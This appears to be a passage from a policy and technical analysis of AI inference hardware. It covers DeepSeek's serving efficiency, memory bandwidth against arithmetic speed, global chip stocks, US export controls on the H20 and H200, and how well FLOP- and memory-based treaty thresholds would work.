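| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56.3% of them already in a stored cache |
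| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Average context per output token | 4,989 tokens |
| Input per prefill server | 73,700 tokens per second, including cached tokens |
| Output per decode server | 14,800 tokens per second |

The figures are consistent. At 14,800 tokens per second per server, producing 168 billion tokens in a day takes 131 servers, and processing the input takes another 95, for a total of about 227, the reported average. The speeds are therefore averages over all servers in use, including periods of low load.

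At peak, the service had 178 TB of HBM, slightly more than the 164 TB in the cluster that trained V3. The service would take about 61 days to use as many chip hours as V3's pre-training did.

The service stored the caches on cheap disks, not in HBM. Prefilling the cached tokens again would have required roughly 120 more servers, or nearly 1,000 H800s.

For prefill, DeepSeek spread the experts over 32 chips, with nine routed experts from each layer on every chip. For decode, it used 144 chips, with two routed experts per layer on each. Both arrangements include 32 spare copies of experts to help balance the load.

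### How busy the chips were

Each decode chip produced 1,850 tokens per second. V3 performs 74 billion operations per token with its weights, or 137 trillion per second at that rate. This is 7% of an H800's peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure given in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). Attention adds about 85 billion operations per token at the average context length. DeepSeek performs these with 16-bit numbers, which halves the chip's peak speed, so they took up another 16%. In total, the chips used about 23% of their peak arithmetic speed.

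The chips used more of their memory bandwidth. The cache for an average context takes 0.35 GB, and reading it once for each of 1,850 tokens per second takes 0.65 TB per second. Each chip also held about 22 GB of weights, which it had to read again at every step. If a step produces one token per session, there are about 21 steps per second, and the weights add 0.46 TB per second. DeepSeek splits batches in two to hide network delays, and if the chip reads the weights separately for each half, they add twice as much. The total is between 1.1 and 1.6 TB per second, or a third to a half of the H800's bandwidth.

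Arithmetic use was low mainly because each weight was applied to too few tokens. At 21 tokens per second per user, a chip had about 88 sessions open. Each chip applied its own copy of the attention weights only to those sessions, but it would have needed about 295 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each expert processed more tokens because it received them from all 144 chips. It handled roughly 350 to 400 per step, or half that in each half of the batch.

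Memory reads still account for at most half the time. The rest presumably went to network transfers, waiting for the most heavily loaded chip, and periods with few users. The chips also had spare memory capacity. The caches of 88 average sessions take 31 GB, so together with the weights they filled about 53 of each chip's 80 GB, not counting working space. DeepSeek could have fitted in more sessions, but each user would probably have got slower answers.

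### The same model on other chips

If memory alone determined how much a chip can serve, chips with similar memory should serve a model about equally well. LMSYS, a research organisation, has published two tests that allow a comparison. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) used 96 H100s. The second test used H20s, which have more memory (96 GB) and bandwidth (4 TB/s) than H800s but do arithmetic far more slowly.

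| Service | Context | 16-bit operations per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, H800 | 4,989 tokens on average | 989 trillion | 14,800 |
| LMSYS, H100 | inputs of 2,000 tokens | 989 trillion | 22,300 |
| LMSYS, H20 | inputs of 4,096 tokens | 148 trillion | 5,700 |

The H100 result is half as high again as DeepSeek's. The contexts were shorter, and a benchmark has no quiet hours.

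The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed and about 20% more bandwidth, and it produced 39% as many tokens. Ranking the two chips by memory would therefore wrongly put the H20 first, and ranking them by arithmetic speed would exaggerate the H800's lead. By the same calculation as for the H800, the H20s used about half of their arithmetic speed. This is partly because V3's attention, with its compressed cache, performs about 242 operations per byte, far more than an H20 can do in the time it takes to read a byte. A model with ordinary attention would suit the H20 better.

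Newer measurements also show that extra memory does not always increase output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists June 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. At 75 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA's B200 produced 255 output tokens per second per chip, while the B300, which has at least 50% more memory, produced 247. This fits the earlier calculation that fast services cannot use extra capacity, although the B300 was ahead at 100 tokens per second. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as the B300 but produced only 91. The three chips ran different software, which may account for much of the gap.

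These tests use requests of fixed length, whereas agent traffic has long contexts, many short tool calls and much reuse of caches. SemiAnalysis has since added recorded agent sessions to its benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which also tests AI models, replays such sessions to find how many agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed, then divides that number by the power the system draws. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The 20-fold gain is a manufacturer's best case, but a chip in those racks has only about twice the memory of an H200, so memory per chip cannot explain most of the gain. Faster links between chips, smaller number formats and better software also help.

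### The world's stock of memory bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB/s and has grown 4.1-fold per year. It calls this total a "rough proxy" for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

To get this number, Epoch AI multiplies the quarterly shipments of each chip by its bandwidth and adds up the results for NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The hardest part is that NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has faster memory. Epoch therefore models the H200's share as an S-shaped curve fitted to six clues, such as the NVIDIA chief executive's statement that the company had sold four million Hopper chips by October 2025.

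When Epoch varied its assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best, the total ranged from 68 to 75 million TB/s and the growth from 4.0- to 4.5-fold. Other errors could be larger. The count includes shipped chips that are not yet running, never will run, or have already worn out, and it leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

DeepSeek's service used about 6,100 TB/s of memory bandwidth on average, less than a ten-thousandth of the total for the world's AI chips. If all those chips served V3 as efficiently per unit of bandwidth, they would produce about 1.9 quadrillion output tokens a day, or over 200,000 for every person on Earth. They would produce as many tokens with R1, which has the same architecture but is considerably more capable. Total bandwidth therefore limits how many tokens can be produced, while their quality depends on the model.

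The total computing power of AI chips has grown a little more slowly than bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that computing power has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The top of that range just reaches the figure for bandwidth. If both central estimates were exact, bandwidth per unit of computing power would double in about three years.

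The chips' specifications give little reason to expect such a large shift. The ridge point, or ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, is 156 operations per byte for an A100, 295 for an H100 and about 290 for a B200. Arithmetic must have grown faster than bandwidth as companies moved from the A100 to the H100. The H200 then lowered the ratio, since it has more bandwidth than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the stock exceeded the computing power of 15 million H100s in early January 2026. The bandwidth estimate equals that of 21 million H100s, but it may cover a slightly later period. Together, these figures suggest about 210 operations per byte for the whole stock, close to the ratio of an H200. Part of the gap between the growth rates may therefore come from differences in method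 or period.

Epoch AI found a still lower growth rate for the computing power added each quarter, about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Comparing this with 4.1 would exaggerate the gap, because the 2.5 figure covers new sales during a slower period, while the 4.1 figure covers the accumulated total since 2022.

On this evidence, the difference is too small and uncertain to matter for comparing capability. Every chip adds both arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth, so the two totals rise together. A company or country with a large share of one will usually have a large share of the other. Exceptions such as the H20 matter mainly for a buyer that depends on one unusual type of chip.

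The gap between growth in computing power and growth in useful service is larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents combines chip sales with measured performance on agent workloads. A regulator who used operations per second to track how many agents the world can run would therefore have underestimated the growth. Bandwidth might have come closer, but Epoch's estimate of 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth covers a different period.

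### Scarce memory

HBM has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on four groups of components:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor silicon | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, HBM's share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every cost could be wrong in the least favourable direction at once, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. These ranges overlap, so a rise is very likely but not certain.

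Memory's larger share of cost could reflect more memory or more expensive memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the larger share to chips with more memory, such as the B300, which has 288 GB compared with the H200's 141 GB. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

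Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies took more than 90% of the world's HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. They could get more silicon by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but nearly all HBM already went into AI chips. Epoch measures HBM supply in dollars, not gigabytes, using market-size estimates from Micron, a memory maker, and infers the number of chips from company revenues. The results are uncertain enough that Epoch gives about a 5% chance that its estimate of the four companies' 2025 demand exceeds its estimate of total supply, which would be impossible.

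Packaging was the main bottleneck in chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM supply replaced it during 2025. Epoch expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. During the shortage, more HBM lets manufacturers build more chips, each of which adds arithmetic as well as memory. HBM supply therefore limits the growth of both training and serving, even though memory rarely limits pre-training directly. HBM production is a useful early sign of how many chips will be built, but not of how their owners will use them.

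### What the stock implies about frontier training

A single training run takes up little of the world's stock. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about the share DeepSeek achieved in training V3, 15 million H100s could perform that many operations in just under a day.

No developer controls the whole stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from data-centre power capacity that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. That is about 11% of the world total in early 2026, and those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine days. Training takes longer because a developer uses only part of its chips for one run. The size of the stock sets a generous upper limit on training runs but is a poor guide to their actual size.

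Estimates for other companies are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at that time and rented much of it to others, so we can't tell who trains or serves models with the memory just from knowing who owns it.

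### Research, training and serving

The clearest figures on how a leading laboratory divides its computing power are for Anthropic in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training (60%) and about $2.7 billion on computing for serving (40%). The first figure comes from press reports. Epoch derived the second from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that computing accounted for all the costs of serving.

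Research accounted for an even larger part at OpenAI in 2024. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of the company's computing power went to work other than serving models and training runs. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing, so the training FLOP of a released model covers a small part of its developer's computing. If Anthropic divided its research budget the same way, final runs would account for about 6% of its total spending on computing.

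These are shares of spending in dollars. Research would probably have a smaller share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs do, as Epoch AI points out. The shares may also be out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. No comparable breakdown of this much larger budget is public.

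Chips can also move between uses. DeepSeek gave some of its servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used its service. On average, the service used 51 fewer servers than at its peak. If all the spare servers went to other work, that freed about 9,800 chip hours a day, almost twice what DeepSeek reported for V3's entire post-training.

Such spare servers are well suited to generating rollouts. At the speed of DeepSeek's service, 51 servers could generate about 65 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 500 steps of reinforcement learning with 8,000 rollouts of 16,000 tokens each. The real number of steps would be lower, because longer contexts slow down decoding and other chips would have to keep up with the updates. Even so, a medium-sized service can supply a substantial amount of reinforcement learning in its spare hours.

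Developers face some obstacles in diverting serving chips to rollouts. The training software has to keep sending updated weights to those chips. Developers also don't control all the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to switch this capacity to research. Serving also brings in revenue that pays for research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a developer that diverts chips may have to turn customers away.

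### More copies or a better model

DeepSeek's service had an average of about 90,000 sessions open at once, all using either V3 or R1. Twice as many chips would have allowed 180,000 sessions, but none of them could have solved a problem that was beyond both models.

A large difference in computing spending between companies also need not produce an equally large difference in capability. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet in October 2026 the best open model in Epoch's index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Distillation and published research may have helped Z.ai catch up, and a lag of several months can matter a lot in a fast-moving field.

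Still, running more copies of a model can let a developer do more. When software can check answers, many attempts solve some problems that one attempt would usually miss, as in the coding experiments by Galanti and colleagues. Copies can also divide up work such as searching a large collection of programs for security flaws. A thousand copies can examine a thousand programs in the time one copy needs for one, even if none of them is better at finding flaws. The number of copies therefore matters to a regulator concerned about the scale of misuse, apart from how capable each copy is.

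Copies of a model contribute to capability most directly by helping to develop new models. They generate the rollouts from which a model learns, and they can write code and run experiments for researchers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Each agent needs memory and bandwidth, but its work is not counted in the training FLOP of the resulting model. If agents speed up research considerably, a company with more serving hardware could build better models sooner. Spending on agents does not measure that speedup, however, because researchers may use many more tokens for a modest gain in progress.

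## How export controls and treaty proposals have used FLOP and memory

Lawmakers regulate AI models by the number of operations used to train them. US export controls on chips first limited arithmetic speed, and since December 2024 they have also limited memory bandwidth.

### What the FLOP thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A developer may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). California's September 2025 law, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶. It requires developers to be open about their safety practices, report incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026).

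The strictest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would set three limits:

| Training FLOP | Rule |
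|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²³ | No further training of a finished model |
| Above 10²⁴ | No training at all |

DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal under Scher and colleagues' proposal. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they chose training FLOP, which is available and fairly easy to measure. Developers could not lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers, since an 8-bit operation would count as much as a 16-bit one.

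In Europe, these thresholds count at least some of the compute used to generate text for a model's own training. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow the same approach. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all computing that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. Rollouts should therefore count, because reinforcement learning uses them to change the parameters.

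SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its training compute total but does not mention synthetic data. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training. Its main articles on training have no explicit rule for rollouts or for data that another model generated beforehand, but it treats data generation as a training method, so inspectors could refuse a method that is not on an approved list.

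Counting rollouts can greatly reduce the amount of training that a compute limit allows. For a model of V3's size, generating a token takes about 74 billion operations and learning from it takes about 222 billion. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ operations would allow learning from about 450 billion tokens if only the learning counted, and from about 340 billion if generation counted too. If the developer generated ten answers for each one it learned from, the limit with generation counted would allow learning from only about 100 billion tokens. Even a full count of operations would not measure how long generation occupies a cluster's chips and memory.

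### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that these thresholds stop working if developers improve models by having them do more work per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from earlier estimates that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. This gives a rule of thumb, counted in factors of ten:

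effective factors of ten = factors of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would gain 2.8 factors of ten (0.7 × 4) and perform almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. By the same rule, about 27 times the usual inference would make it perform like a model trained at the European threshold. A developer could use far more inference on a few important problems and run everything else normally.

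The main reason to doubt the rule of thumb, also from Ord, is that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and getting past it takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. In the experiments by Galanti and colleagues, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks still had no correct program after 500 attempts. The rule of thumb is therefore safest for small increases, on tasks where software can check the answers. But plateaus can move. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

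A developer can also raise the plateau through training, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1 with little extra training FLOP. This supports Ord's conclusion that a threshold can miss large improvements, though part of R1's improvement came from training rather than inference.

Ord considers including inference compute in the threshold but sees a problem. Current rules apply to a dangerous object, the trained model, whereas the new threshold would depend on how each user runs it. One possible fix is a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

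A memory limit would not solve the problem either, because an operator can run the extra attempts one after another on the same chips, though this takes more chip time. Ord notes that if each answer takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

Regulators have done little about inference so far. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, a US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference. The sample is small, and only the EU act was in force, because President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025 and the UK code is not law. The EU also counts inference when its output becomes training data, so the gap is limited to inference by models in use.

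Ansari still considers FLOP thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. For models in use, the paper rates twenty possible controls, such as monitoring and identity checks, and finds that companies already run the basic technology for fifteen. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state trying to evade it.

### Memory in US chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips American companies may sell to China. It measures a chip's arithmetic performance mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,840.

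The first controls, in 2022, restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. The bureau restricted that chip too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it, according to *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

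Memory entered the rules in three steps:

| Date | What the rule covers | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | HBM stacks sold on their own | none | needs a licence above 2 GB/s per square millimetre |
| April 2025 | H20 and comparable chips | none | needs a licence if it matches the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two |
| January 2026 | chips such as the H200 | TPP below 21,000 | total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |

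The December 2024 limit applies to an HBM stack's bandwidth per unit area. It was low enough to cover all HBM then in production, so its purpose was to stop Chinese chip makers from buying HBM at all. The plans had leaked almost six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The rule also did not cover HBM already attached to a processor, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy HBM for its own chips could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of it.

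The April 2025 requirement came in a letter to NVIDIA, which the company disclosed to investors. The letter defined the affected chips by their bandwidth, but the government's stated concern was that Chinese buyers would use them in supercomputers. US rules define a supercomputer by its arithmetic speed and volume rather than its bandwidth, with a threshold of 200 quadrillion single-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

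The January 2026 rule loosened the controls on advanced chips for China. The bureau had normally refused licences for these chips, but it now considers applications case by case if a chip stays below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while NVIDIA's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The H200 is better than the H20 for both training and inference, with more bandwidth and over six times the arithmetic speed, yet the government was willing to license it less than a year after the H20 letter.

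None of the three rules limits memory capacity. They all restrict how fast data can move, not how many gigabytes a chip can hold.

### Comparing the H20 and the H100

The H20 is the clearest example of why the choice of measure matters, because it is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has slightly more memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 15% |
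| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| Ridge point, in operations per byte | 37 | 295 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 output per eight-chip server, in tokens per second | 5,700 | 22,300 | 26% |

The last row comes from the two LMSYS tests, in which the H20s had longer inputs, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

Critics of H20 exports, including Somala and the Institute for Progress, often cite a different result, that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute's source is a SemiAnalysis analysis from November 2023, over a year before DeepSeek released V3. The figure matches the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips, as the roofline model predicts when memory bandwidth is the only limit.

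For a dense model with 16-bit weights, leaving out the cache, memory is the only limit on the H20's speed up to a batch of 37 tokens, and in that range it is 19% faster than the H100. Above 37 tokens, the H20's arithmetic units limit its speed. The two chips are equally fast at a batch of about 44, and the H100 is 2.3 times as fast at 100 and 6.7 times as fast at 295.

Long contexts favour the H20 if a model uses ordinary attention. V3's latent attention needs far more arithmetic per byte, so an H20 would take 5.5 times as long as an H100 for the attention step. Somala accepts that latent attention makes short and medium contexts depend more on arithmetic, but argues that memory still limits very long ones. This is doubtful for V3 on an H20, because arithmetic grows with context length as fast as the number of bytes does. The argument would hold better for models that need fewer operations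 per byte.

The choice of measure also changes how large the disputed sales appear. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. The Institute for Progress called this over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster and then the largest in the world, but Colossus used H100s. The order was equal to about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput, or roughly one Colossus, and to about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth, or roughly eight times Colossus.

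The supercomputer rule also sets no limit on memory. The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the rule's limit on arithmetic speed. A cluster of that size has a fifth of the arithmetic speed of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, but 1.6 times its memory and bandwidth. The calculation uses the H20's speed with TF32, a format with fewer digits than true single precision. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, about 4,500 chips would fit under the limit.

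### Whether inference chips make better models

The Institute for Progress argues that the H20 should be restricted because developers now need inference to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, so inference chips help to build frontier models as well as run them. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export rules, or restricting all data-centre chips that come with controlled HBM. It also argues that Huawei could not easily replace the H20, because Huawei's best chip reached only about 60% of the H100's inference performance and lacked a secure supply of parts.

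Somala goes further and calls inference capacity one of the main factors in how fast innovation happens. Reasoning models generate data that improves the next base model, which developers can turn into a better reasoning model. AI agents that do research would add a second feedback loop, since more inference would let more of them work at once. Somala also warns that older chips remain useful for inference much longer than for training, so delaying a ban would let China build up a lasting stock of them.

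Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out the opposing case without fully endorsing it. Earlier US controls aimed to keep China from developing frontier AI, not to hold back its whole economy. China plans to use AI throughout its economy, so restricting inference chips would look like an attack on its growth. Leicht fears that China might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI project or faster plans for Taiwan. Exports might also keep Chinese developers on NVIDIA's chips, so that domestic chips improve later. The case rests on the technical premise that a country able to import only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model.

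Leicht offers no measurements for that premise, and it is too strong. An H20 trains models slowly, but a buyer can use more of them. About 13,700 H20s, or 1% of the disputed order, would match the arithmetic throughput of DeepSeek's cluster and train V3 in 54 days if they ran as efficiently. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that Tencent used H20s for Hunyuan-Large, which took about as much training FLOP as V3, though the published instructions cover only fine-tuning.

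GPT-4.5 would be much harder to train on H20s. If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations is right, training would take around 420,000 H20s six months at the same efficiency. The order included enough chips, but the cluster would have twice as many as Colossus and would exceed the supercomputer rule's limit many times over.

The case for a ban is also incomplete, because its advocates do not show how many chips reinforcement learning requires. The best published example is still MiniMax-M1, which used 512 H800s. Even if H20s had worked at only 15% of the speed of those chips, about 3,400 would have been enough, and China already had around a million. At that scale, another 1.3 million chips would mostly have run models for customers, as Leicht's argument implies. More of them would have gone to reinforcement learning if it has since become hundreds of times larger, but frontier developers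 don't publish the figures needed to check this.

If a company uses H20s to serve its customers, it can use its better chips for training, which complicates the distinction between training and deployment. Leicht acknowledges this argument, which supports limiting a country's total computing power, but objects on political grounds that China would see such a limit as an attempt to slow its economy. That may be a good reason to reject the policy, but it does not refute the claim that H20s indirectly help Chinese developers train models.

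Somala's estimate of China's efficiency is weaker. Somala takes DeepSeek's R1 to be about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1, and reasons that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would outweigh a 15-fold disadvantage in hardware. But the comparison uses prices, which include profit margins. DeepSeek also published R1 and the methods behind it, so American companies can run the same model just as efficiently.

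The Trump administration later cleared the H20 for export, and the Chinese government then warned companies against using it, according to Leicht. Because both governments changed course, it is hard to tell how either policy affected Chinese models, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### What a treaty would miss

No published treaty draft appears to base its thresholds on memory. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses training FLOP for models and operations per second for hardware. It would require governments to register and monitor every cluster with more arithmetic speed than 16 H100s. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that HBM matters for training but judge it less important than arithmetic. Rahman, at the same institute, found that every threshold for cluster size proposed or enacted so far uses arithmetic speed alone.

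A treaty of this kind would leave some large inference clusters unmonitored. A cluster could have up to 107 H20s and stay below the limit. At that size, it would have 10.3 TB of HBM, eight times as much as 16 H100s. It could generate over six billion tokens a day with V3 at the speed LMSYS measured. Scher and colleagues focus on training and accept that controls on inference would be more invasive. They write that governments would need to control both training and inference if someone had already trained a model that is dangerous to run.

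The clusters could also train a model together. Rahman examines DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data for some steps. The sites then exchange compressed changes over the internet and average them. They communicate rarely, so an ordinary connection is fast enough. But each site, or each small group of sites, must have room for the whole model and the data used to train it.

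Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit and trains for up to two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangement for four targets, with connections of 100 megabits per second:

| Training FLOP | Sites | Chips per site | HBM per site | Model size | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 91 billion | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 160 billion | $31 million |
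| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | 250 billion | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 180 billion, split over two sites | $3.8 billion |

The A100 is attractive because it has a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic speed. Fifty A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100s but have three times the memory. A site with less memory has to train a smaller model on more tokens, which uses the same number of operations less efficiently.

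Rahman therefore proposes that governments also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that fits on one unregistered site would shrink from about 240 to 91 billion parameters. A developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. The extra sites would also require more staff and purchases, which would create more chances of detection. Rahman rates the measure moderately effective and does not claim it would prevent evasion.

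The simulation's results suggest that the memory limit's effect would be uneven. The cheapest arrangements for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations already use sites with exactly 1,280 GB, so the limit would not affect them. A developer could still break the treaty's 10²⁴ limit with two sites and $1.6 million. The effect also depends on internet speed. At 300 megabits per second, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ operations also uses 16 H100s per site, though the resulting model would be weaker than the one with 160 billion parameters.

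All these results depend on extrapolation. The experiments behind the efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters. The largest real run of this type, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the existing thresholds but much less certain about costs and quality above 10²⁶ operations.

A memory limit alone would have the opposite weakness. Google's TPU v6e has only 32 GB of memory per chip, so 40 chips would stay within a 1,280 GB limit while performing as many operations per second as 37 H100s. The limit also would not restrict how long a cluster runs.

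Limits on FLOP and on memory would also push developers towards different models. With 10²⁴ operations, a developer could train a sparse model of V3's size on 4.5 trillion tokens, but a dense model with as many parameters on only 250 billion. A FLOP limit would therefore favour models with many experts, unless inspectors refused to approve that design. A memory limit would favour small models trained for a long time, or models that reuse their layers. It would also not stop a developer from turning a model like V3 into a reasoning model like R1.
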